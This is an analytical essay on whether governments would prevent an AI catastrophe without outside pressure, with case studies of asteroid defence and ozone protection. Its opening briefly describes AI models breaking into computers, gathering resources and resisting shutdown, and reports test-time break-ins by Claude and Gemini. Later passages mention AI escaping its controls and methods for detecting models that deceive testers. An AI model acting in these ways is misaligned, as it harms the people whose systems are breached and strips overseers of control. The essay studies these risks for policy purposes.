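# Would governments deal with the danger of an AI catastrophe unprompted, and how far can they be relied on?

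## The argument that governments will act, and what it assumes

An AI catastrophe is harm from artificial intelligence on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. Most discussion concerns two ways that frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, could cause one. A person or a state could use a model as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen or shut down a power grid. Or a model could act on aims of its own that conflict with human interests. It could break into computers, acquire money and machines, and prevent people from switching it off. Nothing on that scale has happened, though smaller break-ins have. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems during tests, and that Google's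 Gemini hacked three companies in May. The paper adds that models are not yet willing or able to do something like disable the power grid of the whole American Northeast.

Some people who accept that an AI catastrophe is possible still expect governments to prevent it. They reason that the danger will be visible, and that presidents and generals don't want to die or lose power any more than anyone else does. Others think governments will act only under pressure from dedicated effort, meaning work by people outside the ordinary business of government (scientists, campaigners, funders, company staff) to make governments act on a danger. The disagreement matters to people deciding where to give money or what work to do, because if governments would do about as well as anyone could hope without prompting, a donor or campaigner can change little, however large the danger is.

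### The argument for hope

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the safety of smarter-than-human AI, wrote down the optimistic case in 2013 as an "argument for hope". He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk. Muehlhauser did not endorse the argument himself, and he warned that Shulman might not endorse the details. It runs as follows, where "elites" means leaders in government and business:

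1. If visible signals precede human-level AI, elites will probably take safety measures.
2. Visible signals will probably precede it.
3. So elites will probably take safety measures.
4. If they take them, they will get the world through the arrival of human-level AI just fine.

The history of the field gave reasons to expect signals. New ideas in AI often need years of tweaking before they work well, and performance in vision, speech, games and robotics had mostly improved smoothly. Tests comparing machines with people would become more thorough and more frequent as the goal got nearer. Observers could also track how good AI systems were at improving themselves, the ability that worried people most.

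Muehlhauser cited effective measures against asteroids and large sums spent on climate change as precedents for governments responding. He also argued that even selfish politicians would have reason to act, because although they may expect people in other countries to bear the worst of global warming, an AI that escapes human control threatens them, their families and their nations along with everybody else. He thought, too, that information was becoming steadily easier to get.

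Of the argument's assumptions, the claim that safety measures would work has the least support. Leaders could find good advice by crude signs such as Nobel prizes. The AI designs that are easiest to build might also let people easily adjust an AI's tendency to act, early AI systems might help make later ones safe, and arms races might be overcome. These are guesses about engineering and diplomacy, and a leader's wish to survive does not make them true.

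Muehlhauser admitted that the argument is not deductively valid, and part of the problem is the word "probably". If someone gives an 80 per cent chance to signals appearing, the same to leaders responding if they do, and the same to the response working, the chance that the world avoids catastrophe this way is about 51 per cent.

It did not reassure him much. He wrote that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and he had in mind the 2008 financial crisis, the Iraq War and climate change. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals above 10 per cent, and he expected whatever safety measures the elites took to fall short. He treated climate change both as a problem that attracts large resources and as one that elites have handled badly, which suggests that governments can act on a danger without doing enough about it.

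In a follow-up, *Elites and AI*, Muehlhauser (2013) answered "probably not" to the question of whether elites would cope with AI, and collected other people's opinions. Several of these people worked at MIRI, and he said the sample represented no particular group. Two of the opinions disagree about self-interest. One came from Anna Salamon, a MIRI researcher, who argued that somebody would have profited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first and conquered the world, whereas nobody profits if an AI kills everyone, so everyone has reason to solve the problem together.

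The economist James Miller agreed that nobody wants the catastrophe but thought that states might race towards it anyway. Suppose the American and Chinese militaries can each build superhuman AI slowly, with less risk of destroying humanity, or quickly, with more. If the United States knows that China will go slowly, it can greatly improve its chance of being first by hurrying, and the first state with an obedient superhuman AI could shut down every rival project. If China goes quickly, the United States would rather hurry too than lose. The same reasoning applies to China, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both hurry even though both would prefer that both went slowly.

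Whether the dilemma holds depends on how much a state gains by hurrying and how much danger it adds. Suppose haste raises a state's chance of winning by *w* and the chance that everybody dies by *d*. Hurrying is worthwhile only if *w* times the value of winning exceeds *d* times the value of everything the state would lose. A government that believes *d* is large has no motive to hurry, whatever its rival does, while one that believes *d* is tiny will hurry even if it is wrong. Salamon's argument from self-interest therefore depends largely on governments believing in the danger. The economist Robin Hanson dismissed Miller's assumptions as extreme and unlikely, though Muehlhauser noted that Hanson did not explain why.

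The AI researcher Paul Christiano, another of the optimists, based his optimism on gradual progress. He expected each problem of controlling an AI system to arrive after a slightly easier one with slightly lower stakes. He also argued that developers have a commercial reason to fix a badly controlled system, because it is a bad product. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, thought that even with steady progress in capability and apparent progress in safety, some AI would eventually cross a threshold and escape its controls, perhaps after elites had made a last-minute effort that came too late. They disagree about whether small failures of control resemble the large one closely enough for people to learn from them.

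### Sleepwalk bias and regulation by default

The philosopher Stefan Schubert gave a more general reason for optimism in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016). He argued that people who predict the future tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid a disaster, a tendency he called sleepwalk bias. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert revolution. People who predicted that resources would run out, or that computers would fail at the start of 2000, likewise didn't account for the people who would work on the problem.

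He found two causes. First, it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will change it. Second, people blur the difference between predicting and warning. A warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts, and it may rouse nobody because everyone knows that somebody will act. A flat prediction of disaster is more alarming, so it moves more people to act and helps prevent the disaster it describes.

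Schubert accepted that people can sleepwalk into a catastrophe. In an addition to the essay, he listed circumstances that make this more likely: the catastrophe comes too fast, people cannot easily see it coming, voters have more pressing concerns, conflict or free-riding hinders a response, or the problem turns out to be technically harder than it looked. All of these could plausibly apply to an AI catastrophe, so his essay is less reassuring about AI than about most dangers.

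The evidence for the bias is also a handful of anecdotes. Readers answered with anecdotes of their own. Diplomats in 1914 had more than a month to stop a war and failed, and traders in 2008 assumed that the authorities were managing the risk. One reader pointed out that a proper test would need a representative sample of past warnings and a record of how each turned out, which nobody in the discussion had. Schubert replied that he claimed only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens. He had already warned against complacency: "If pessimistic predictions may be self-defeating, so may optimistic predictions."

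Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, applied the point to AI regulation in November 2023. He said that many stories about AI disaster rest on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity", which events had begun to refute. He listed President Biden's executive order on AI safety, Britain's AI safety summit, hearings in Congress, a statement by leading scientists about the risk of extinction, and an open letter calling for a pause in training larger models. All this came while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. Barnett inferred from the timing that impressive new language models had prompted most of it, rather than effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much work on AI risk.

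He expected the pattern to continue because people think ahead and often listen to experts, because AI would improve noticeably over years, leaving time to study its failures, and because people naturally care about not being killed by AI. He advised worrying less about whether regulation would happen and more about whether it would be any good. He recalled the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed with strong bipartisan support and which made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when the copying itself was lawful.

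Barnett also gave a probability of 60 to 90 per cent that the United States would adopt, before 2035, AI safety rules with sensible requirements for detecting whether the most powerful models deceive testers about their aims. Testers might place a model in a simulated world, alter its weights and question it in that "drunk" state, have a second model judge whether it was lying, or look for hidden motives in its internal workings. He did not say that any of these methods would be foolproof.

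Only some of Barnett's evidence still holds. Trump rescinded the Biden order, according to the Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term*, which predicted that he would restore some of it. By June 2026 there was a new executive order on advanced AI and a bipartisan draft bill, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A February 2026 copy of *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*, a page from the prediction market Manifold, shows an 82 per cent chance on what appears to be Barnett's own question.

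Even if governments act as forecast, they may act too late. Rules that arrive in 2034 may come several years after the models they were needed for. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes this as the "pacing problem", familiar to scholars of regulation: technology often moves too quickly for laws to keep up. Barnett himself allowed that governments might take aggressive action so badly designed that it barely changed the odds of extinction. The scientists' statement and the open letter on his list were attempts by outsiders to make governments act, so they show that society was paying attention but cannot show what governments would have done if left alone.

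### Doubts about the warning and about the response

People can fail to respond to a danger even when its signs are obvious. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, begins with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke drifted into the room. Five of the eight groups did not react or report the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students sitting alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10 per cent of the time.

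Yudkowsky argues that people keep still because they fear looking foolish. Each glances at the others and sees calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Philosophers and economists call this shared awareness common knowledge.

Yudkowsky expected many signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level ability, was coming. But he expected no event before the end that would show everybody that the time to act had come, and that everybody else knew it too. Sceptics can always say of an impressive result that the task was easier than people had thought, and they are sometimes right. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about general intelligence. Insiders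 do little better at reading the signs. Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he and his brother flew. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one.

Yudkowsky's case has held up well so far for milestones of ability. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists feats that people once proposed as alarms, including playing chess and Go, passing a Turing test, making art and driving cars. AI systems have now achieved them, but this has not led to wide agreement that AGI was close. The same page distinguishes alarms from warning shots, which are harmful events, short of catastrophe, that show the public and leaders a larger danger. Its example is an AI trying to break out of a laboratory, and the break-ins of 2026 come fairly close to that. Yudkowsky's case is weaker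 for warning shots, because an accident with victims is probably harder to explain away than a test score.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubted in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021) that alarms matter so much. She described a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which people who sat among calm actors stayed put even though a real fire alarm was ringing. She argued that societies respond to most dangers without any alarm, as evidence builds up, discussion spreads, and a few brave people speak early despite the embarrassment. She thought fear of looking silly slows this process without stopping it, but conceded that it "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". One reader replied that the rarity of natural alarms is the problem, because creating common knowledge takes resources that nobody has committed.

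I find it hard to count Grace's answer as support for the argument for hope.

 The people who speak early and accept the embarrassment are mostly scientists and campaigners, and what they do is dedicated effort.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss this in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that policymakers in Washington often believe the AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry often say that regulation will fix the problem. Their main example is the chief executive of Google, who called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" and argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally against it. If enough people in power reason like this, each has an excuse to leave the work to somebody else.

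Their evidence is mostly their own conversations. They also cite an unnamed policy adviser, who said that as of June 2025 Congress generally did not believe the companies' statements that they were working on superintelligence. This evidence fits Schubert's caution about optimistic predictions, but it cannot show how common the attitude is.

Other critics accept that governments will act but expect them to make matters worse. Most of the harm from a global catastrophe would fall outside any one country's borders and beyond the next election, so politicians have only weak reasons to prevent it. They also have strong reasons to want better weapons than their rivals. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while they raced each other to build bombs. Even well-intentioned efforts may go wrong in the legislature. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI's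 Sam Altman describing superhuman machine intelligence as a threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. These critics also cite the American environmental laws of the 1970s, which campaigners fought for and won, and which now delay solar and wind farms.

The usual reply is that regulating companies and arming the military are separate decisions. Companies also do much of the basic research, so rules that slow them would slow military AI as well. The critics' point about incentives also conflicts with the selfish motive in the argument for hope, because a catastrophe that kills everyone would reach every country and might happen before the next election. How strongly that motivates leaders depends on whether they believe it.

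### A first search for precedents

History offers a way to test some of this. In 2013 MIRI asked Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, to look at how policy-makers had handled comparable dangers. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* sets out six features that would make a past case a good analogy:

- the threat may arrive at a somewhat unpredictable time;
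- the world has very little experience of it;
- a good outcome may require hard global coordination;
- adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance;
- policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve the problem;
- failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit people everywhere.

Several obvious candidates for comparison with AI were poor matches. Climate change was expected to hurt poor people in poor countries far more than policy-makers. Magnetic storms from the sun were too small a danger. Even the highest estimate of their cost, $30 billion a year, came to $1.5 trillion over fifty years, while the 2008 financial crisis cost Americans about $13 trillion. Smallpox had been around for millennia before anyone set out to eradicate it.

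The financial crisis was a closer parallel, and Sinick called it "a small but significant challenge" to the view that policy-makers would deal successfully with AI risk. It hurt many kinds of people, apparently including many of those in power, yet policy-makers failed to foresee and prevent it. Larry Summers and other officials ignored warnings from Brooksley Born, a financial regulator, about excessive borrowing. No agency was responsible for some of the risks, so everyone could assume they were someone else's job. Sinick thought the same overconfidence and gaps between agencies could recur with AI. His finding carries a little extra weight because he was an optimist, and Muehlhauser quoted him as one in *Elites and AI*.

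The comparison has obvious weaknesses. Hardly anyone's life was at stake in 2008, some of the bankers responsible collected large bonuses, and the coordination required was national rather than global. MIRI also says repeatedly that the research was thin. Sinick's account of the crisis rested on one book, *After the Music Stopped* by the economist Alan Blinder, and for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer he summarised the first hundred pages of another. He judged that leaders had made many poor decisions in the Cuban missile crisis, but MIRI labelled his conclusion a guess. MIRI published after only a few cases to get feedback, and drew no confident conclusions about its main questions. The criteria are more useful than the verdicts, but they leave out whether anybody had to push for action, which matters a great deal here.

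### Six questions for any past danger

The argument that governments will act and the objections to it can be reduced to six questions, which apply to an asteroid or a virus as well as to AI.

1. Was the danger visible in time? Muehlhauser's optimist needs signals that come early enough to allow preparation.
2. Did those in charge believe the warning? The students in the smoke could all see it.
3. Did acting serve their interest? Salamon's point applies only where leaders themselves stand to lose, and know it.
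4. Did rivalry hold them back? Miller's two militaries both prefer caution and both hurry.
5. Was the response sufficient and in time? A law, a treaty or a budget is evidence of action, and may still be too weak or too late.
6. Would it have come without dedicated effort?

The last question is the hardest to answer because there is no record of what would have happened without the campaigners. Reports, minutes, budgets and casualty figures help answer the others.

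Efforts to reduce a danger also tend to grow as the danger does. In 2023 new language models alarmed scientists, campaigners and officials within the same few months, so Barnett's list of events would look much the same whether the officials were responding to the models or to the campaigners. The effect of early work is even harder to judge if it averts a disaster, because people may later conclude that the danger was never serious or that governments would have handled it anyway.

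The argument also depends on what counts as unprompted. A scientist who discovers a danger will usually tell someone about it, and if that alone is enough to make a government act, the optimists' argument mostly holds. It is weaker if the scientist has to lobby for ten years, funded by a foundation. Even then, someone else might have done the same work a little later, and for some dangers that would have been soon enough.

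Some evidence helps show whether a government acted unprompted. Officials may have started work before any campaign reached them, or left papers that explain why they acted. If several countries faced the same danger and only some had active campaigners, comparing them can suggest how much the campaigning added, although countries with active campaigners usually differ in other ways too.

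## Asteroids: a danger that governments pay to prevent

Asteroid defence was one of Muehlhauser's precedents for governments taking a danger seriously, and it is probably the most favourable one. The argument for hope works only if a purely selfish government ought to pay more to prevent a catastrophe than governments pay now, so that question comes before the history.

### What a selfish state should pay

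When governments write rules for cars and power stations, their cost-benefit analyses use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they assign to reducing risk enough to prevent one expected death. American agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to cut their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

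Carl Shulman, whose reasoning lay behind the argument for hope, later applied this method to catastrophes with the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, consider a package of American measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money would go on biology, including vaccine prototypes and a network to watch rivers and waste water for new pathogens. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and assume that the package lowers the chance of one this decade by 0.1 percentage points. The sum runs as follows:

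1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe, if it happens, is at least 5/9.
2. The package therefore cuts each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 percentage points.
3. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
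5. If the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade and officials discount it by 7 per cent a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though the calculation counts only Americans. Americans already alive would receive about 80 per cent of the years of life saved, so the benefit is still about $517 billion if future generations are excluded too. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefit is over twenty times the cost.

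The result depends on the estimate that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend this estimate by asking the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and to accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their cautious figures, the package breaks even at about one in 1,600, which leaves little room for error. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 1.85 per cent per decade. No event of this size has ever happened, so nobody can check the estimates against a record.

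The calculation also favours large countries. A state with 10 million people would gain about $20 billion from the same package at the same prices, and would do better to let the United States pay. Shulman and Thornley note that a coalition could afford measures too expensive for any one member. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck raise a different objection, that the usual analysis considers one catastrophe at a time. According to the American Economic Association's summary of their work, a government should weigh all possible catastrophes together, because each is a background risk that affects which other risks are worth taking.

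The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk*, asks a similar question about AI alone. In his model a person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. At the best division, a dollar moved from one to the other would gain nothing, and this gives

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *δ* is the risk, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one per cent. *v* is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. If an American life is worth $10 million and consumption is $56,000 a year, *v* is about 180. With a risk of 1 per cent and a low guess of 0.01 for *η*, the right side is 1.8 per cent, so spending should be nearly 2 per cent of national income.

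Jones's full model gives a much larger answer. Its main assumptions are:

- with no spending, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years;
- money can remove at most half of that risk;
- spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part;
- future generations count for nothing.

The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on safety every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. The share is so large because safety spending works far better here than in the rough calculation. Here *η*, which nobody has measured, comes out at 0.275.

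To allow for this ignorance, Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 per cent and varying the other uncertain figures too. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent, and about 65 per cent of the runs justified spending at least 1 per cent. But in a third of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. If the baseline risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the model would justify no spending. Jones told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the estimate for Stanford's business school, that he could not say exactly what the right number was. His model makes a good case for substantial spending but gives little guidance on the amount.

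A state can have a strong interest in preventing a catastrophe without anyone in its government having much reason to work on it. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the United States is "seriously underspending" on preventing catastrophes. Their explanation is that a safer world benefits many people, but whoever works for it bears much of the burden and gets a small part of the benefit. Politicians and regulators gain little by taking up the cause while the public knows little about the risks, and voters seldom reward anyone for preventing a disaster. Shulman and Thornley expect the remedy to come from dedicated effort by people willing to spend their own time and money drawing attention to the danger.

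### How the United States came to search the sky

In 1989 astronomers noticed that an asteroid several hundred metres wide had just passed Earth. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, a professional society, urged Congress to order studies, and Congress asked NASA for two. One was to find ways to speed up the search for such objects. The other, according to NASA, was to define systems for changing an asteroid's orbit or destroying it.

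NASA's report of the first study, *The Spaceguard Survey*, came out in 1992. It accepted that a large impact was extremely unlikely in any given year, but argued that the consequences would be so terrible that preparing was prudent anyway. Objects more than a kilometre wide posed the greatest risk. The report said a search would probably give decades of warning, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path centuries ahead once they have found it. A nearly complete census would take several centuries at the existing rate of discovery, but NASA estimated that a new international network could finish one in about 25 years. *An international program to protect the earth from impact catastrophe* described the network as six telescopes with apertures of two to three metres.

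Nobody built it. Then in July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter, and some left dark marks as large as Earth. Astronomers had found the comet the year before and predicted the collision, so much of the world was watching. The collision resembled a warning shot, except that it harmed nobody. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* links the House science committee's work on asteroids to the leadership of George Brown, a California Democrat. The committee wanted a plan, and a working group under Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, produced NASA's *NEO Survey Workgroup Report*, which suggested a five-year budget.

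In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre wide within ten years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s New NEO Mission Will Substantially Reduce Time to Find Hazardous Asteroids*. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's orbit. The directive came six years after the scientists' report and four years after the comet. NASA made quick progress once it had a goal. Harris and Morrison (2002), in *Spaceguard*, counted 587 of the large asteroids by January 2002, and the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) judged that NASA was close to the target by 2009.

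The next goal went worse. The George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005 gave NASA fifteen years to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide. One of these would be unlikely to end civilisation but could devastate a region. In the law's first finding, preserved in the US Code's *Near-Earth Objects* (2018), Congress called near-Earth objects "a serious and credible threat to humankind". But the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reported that Congress had failed to provide specific funding for the search. In 2010 NASA was spending $4 million a year on surveys and well under $1 million on ways to prevent an impact, according to SpaceNews.

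A National Academies committee judged a heat-detecting telescope in space the most effective way to meet the 2005 goal, SpaceNews reported. Many asteroids are as dark as coal, and telescopes on the ground can hardly search near the Sun. A heat-detecting telescope in space can find dark asteroids and look closer to the Sun. It can also estimate their size better, since a small bright asteroid and a large dark one may look alike in ordinary light. In December 2018, NASA officials were pressing for such a telescope, but even with its help they expected to finish the search no earlier than 2034, according to Physics Today's *NASA pushes for asteroid detection satellite*.

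Two years later NASA postponed a decision on whether to continue the project, now called NEO Surveyor, for unexplained budget reasons. Dreier (2020), in *NASA Abruptly Delays a Critical Planetary Defense Mission*, called the project a "long-planned, oft-delayed response" to the 2005 law. Dreier works for the Planetary Society, a membership organisation that campaigns for space science. NASA confirmed funding for the telescope's final design and construction in November 2022, nearly two years after the legal deadline for finishing the whole search.

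### A test, an alarm and an unfinished search

By then NASA had tested a defence. Earth travels its own width in about seven minutes, so a small push given years ahead can delay or advance an asteroid enough to make it miss. In September 2022 the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART, crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no threat to Earth. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, which made the effect easy to measure from the ground. The collision shortened its orbit of nearly twelve hours by about half an hour, and NASA had set the minimum for success at just over a minute.

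DART was the world's first demonstration of asteroid deflection, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's audit *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). Crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid, as DART did, is still the only method NASA has demonstrated. Others, such as nuclear explosions or a slow pull from a spacecraft's gravity, remain proposals. NASA also chose the date of the DART test, but an asteroid discovered a few months before impact would leave no time to design and launch a similar mission.

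Soon afterwards, a newly discovered asteroid tested the warning system. In late 2024 a telescope built to give last-minute alerts discovered 2024 YR4, and NASA's automatic monitoring found that it might strike Earth on 22 December 2032. *An asteroid’s threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (The Space Review, 2025) explains that new discoveries often appear to have some chance of impact, because astronomers have only a few observations from which to project the orbit. Further observations narrow the range of possible paths. While Earth remains within that range, it takes up a growing share of it, so the estimated odds of impact can rise before falling to zero.

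In January 2025 one asteroid's odds of hitting Earth passed 1 per cent. NASA's rules require it to notify the White House, Congress and other agencies whenever an object more than 10 metres wide reaches that level, and NASA also alerted the United Nations through an international network of astronomers. The odds peaked at about 3 per cent in February, and later that month new measurements showed that the risk was negligible for the next century. NASA had no such procedure in 2014. Because it had one by 2025, nobody had to persuade an official that this asteroid deserved attention.

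The search is less than half done. The NASA Office of Inspector General put the share of 140-metre objects found at 45 per cent in April 2025, up from 24 per cent in September 2014. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* estimates that there are about 25,000 in total, so nearly 14,000 would still be missing. The programme that finds and tracks them had $41 million for the 2025 financial year. That excludes NEO Surveyor, for which tight budgets forced a change of plan that raised the expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed the launch from 2026 to June 2028 at the latest.

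The project has since run ahead of that revised schedule. Global Science's *Un nuovo ‘investigatore’ di asteroidi* reports that the telescope is being assembled and tested, with launch no earlier than September 2027. In October 2026 NASA (2026) announced progress on the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest part. The mission must find two thirds of the potentially hazardous objects of this size within five years, and aims for 90 per cent within ten to twelve. If all goes well, NASA will reach the 90 per cent target in the late 2030s, well after the 2020 deadline.

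### How asteroids answer the six questions

Astronomers could find dangerous asteroids by searching for them, but someone had to pay for the search. The largest asteroids can be seen decades before they could hit, but smaller ones still arrive without warning. In June 2020 an asteroid between 50 and 200 metres wide passed inside the Moon's orbit, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards. The NASA Office of Inspector General estimates that an impact would have released the energy of 200 megatons of TNT and flattened buildings more than 20 kilometres away.

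Officials had little trouble believing the warnings. Craters, the extinction of the dinosaurs and the scars on Jupiter show what impacts do, and astronomers can use Newton's laws to predict where a known asteroid will be. In February 2013 a rock 18 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. An official who doubts a 1 per cent chance of impact can ask for more observations and usually get an answer within weeks, but nobody can settle Jones's 1 per cent figure for AI that way.

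Acting on the asteroid danger served the government's interest and cost little. With each life valued at $11.8 million, the $41 million annual search is worth its cost if it is expected to save about four American lives a year. Shulman and Thornley's package would cost nearly 800 times as much per year. No industry profits from asteroids staying undiscovered, and some companies profit from the search. BAE Systems, for instance, is building parts of NEO Surveyor. The search also has public support. In a 2023 Pew survey cited by the NASA Office of Inspector General, six in ten Americans called monitoring asteroids a top priority for NASA.

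Rivalry between states hardly affected efforts to prevent asteroid impacts. A state that searches for asteroids gives no advantage to an enemy that doesn't, and an asteroid cannot be used to win a war. Rival states might well object if anyone proposed deflecting an asteroid with nuclear explosions, but so far no such deflection has been needed.

The United States' response was sufficient for large asteroids but not for smaller ones. For objects over a kilometre wide, which pose most of the danger of a global catastrophe, it set a target and came close to meeting it on time for very little money. This success supports the argument for hope. For smaller objects, the government created a legal duty but underfunded it for most of the period allowed. As late as May 2025, NASA's planetary defence office was overseen by one full-time civil servant, with help from a contractor.

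Political support has not made the programme secure, either. Members of both parties praised it at a 2025 House hearing held after the scare over 2024 YR4. Payload's *Congress Examines NASA’s Planetary Protection Duty* (2025) listed the delays among the subjects lawmakers meant to raise. The Trump administration had just proposed cutting NASA's budget by 24 per cent and its science funding, which includes asteroid defence, by 47 per cent, according to Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder to*. The administration also proposed cancelling a mission to study Apophis, an asteroid more than 300 metres wide that will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in April 2029.

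The United States probably would not have done this when it did without dedicated effort. A professional society asked for the first studies. Astronomers wrote the plans of 1992 and 1995, and some of them also counted asteroids towards the goal that Congress eventually set, including David Morrison, who led the 1992 study and co-wrote the 2002 count. Others spent much of the following two decades arguing for a space telescope that the 2005 law had made almost unavoidable. These people were few, and many worked for NASA or on its grants, so it is hard to separate outside pressure from ordinary government business.

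Some of the later pressure came from inside the government. In 2014 the NASA Office of Inspector General recommended a formal programme, and officials used that advice to justify creating the planetary defence office in 2016. In 2020 the Inspector General's office told NASA to ask Congress for the money to complete the search, and NASA later committed funds to NEO Surveyor. Auditors can hold an agency to a goal that is already in law, but astronomers had to get this goal into law first.

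## The ozone layer: a global agreement that worked

Protecting the ozone layer was harder than searching for asteroids, which takes no business away from any company. Governments had to shut down a profitable industry, and no country could do the job alone. That makes this case a better test of whether states can cooperate against a global danger, and they have mostly succeeded.

Ozone is a form of oxygen. A layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, threatened this layer. Manufacturers first used CFCs in refrigerators because the other coolants could catch fire or poison people. Later they also used them in air conditioners and, above all, as the propellant in spray cans.

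### From a theory to a ban on spray cans

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina argued that CFCs drift slowly into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine sets off a chain of reactions that destroys ozone but leaves the chlorine free to destroy more, so a small amount can do a lot of damage. They predicted this from chemistry, and nobody had yet seen CFCs thin the ozone layer. But scientists had linked ozone loss to skin cancer in 1971, and estimated that losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause another 7,000 cases a year.

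The United States then used nearly half of the world's CFCs. *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), describes how quickly Americans responded. The press covered the theory heavily, and consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. An executive from DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a Senate panel that the theory was pure speculation. Congress was not persuaded and in 1977 authorised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate anything that might reasonably be expected to damage the ozone layer and endanger health. A year later the EPA banned CFC propellants except for essential uses, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95 per cent. Sunstein thinks people responded so readily because they could easily picture skin cancer and had little trouble giving up spray cans.

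Most of Western Europe did very little. Officials thought the science too weak to justify the cost, and the public was fairly indifferent. Chemical companies warned that controls would destroy tens of thousands of jobs, and most governments settled for voluntary codes. Britain earned a good deal of foreign currency from CFC exports, and its ministers listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. Europe soon overtook the United States as the main source of CFC emissions.

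American policy stalled too after Ronald Reagan won the presidency in 1980. In 1982 American delegates to international talks said they would not have banned the aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew now. The American position changed again in 1983, apparently in part because William Ruckelshaus had replaced Anne Gorsuch as head of the EPA. The United States began asking other countries to copy its ban, which would protect Americans at almost no extra cost. European leaders accused it of scaremongering, and the talks went nowhere.

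### The hole and DuPont's change of mind

In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which the United Nations weather agency credits with recognising ozone loss as a global problem (WMO, 2025). They promised to cooperate on research and monitoring but accepted no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported in *Nature* that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. By 1987 the thinned region, known as the ozone hole, was as large as the United States.

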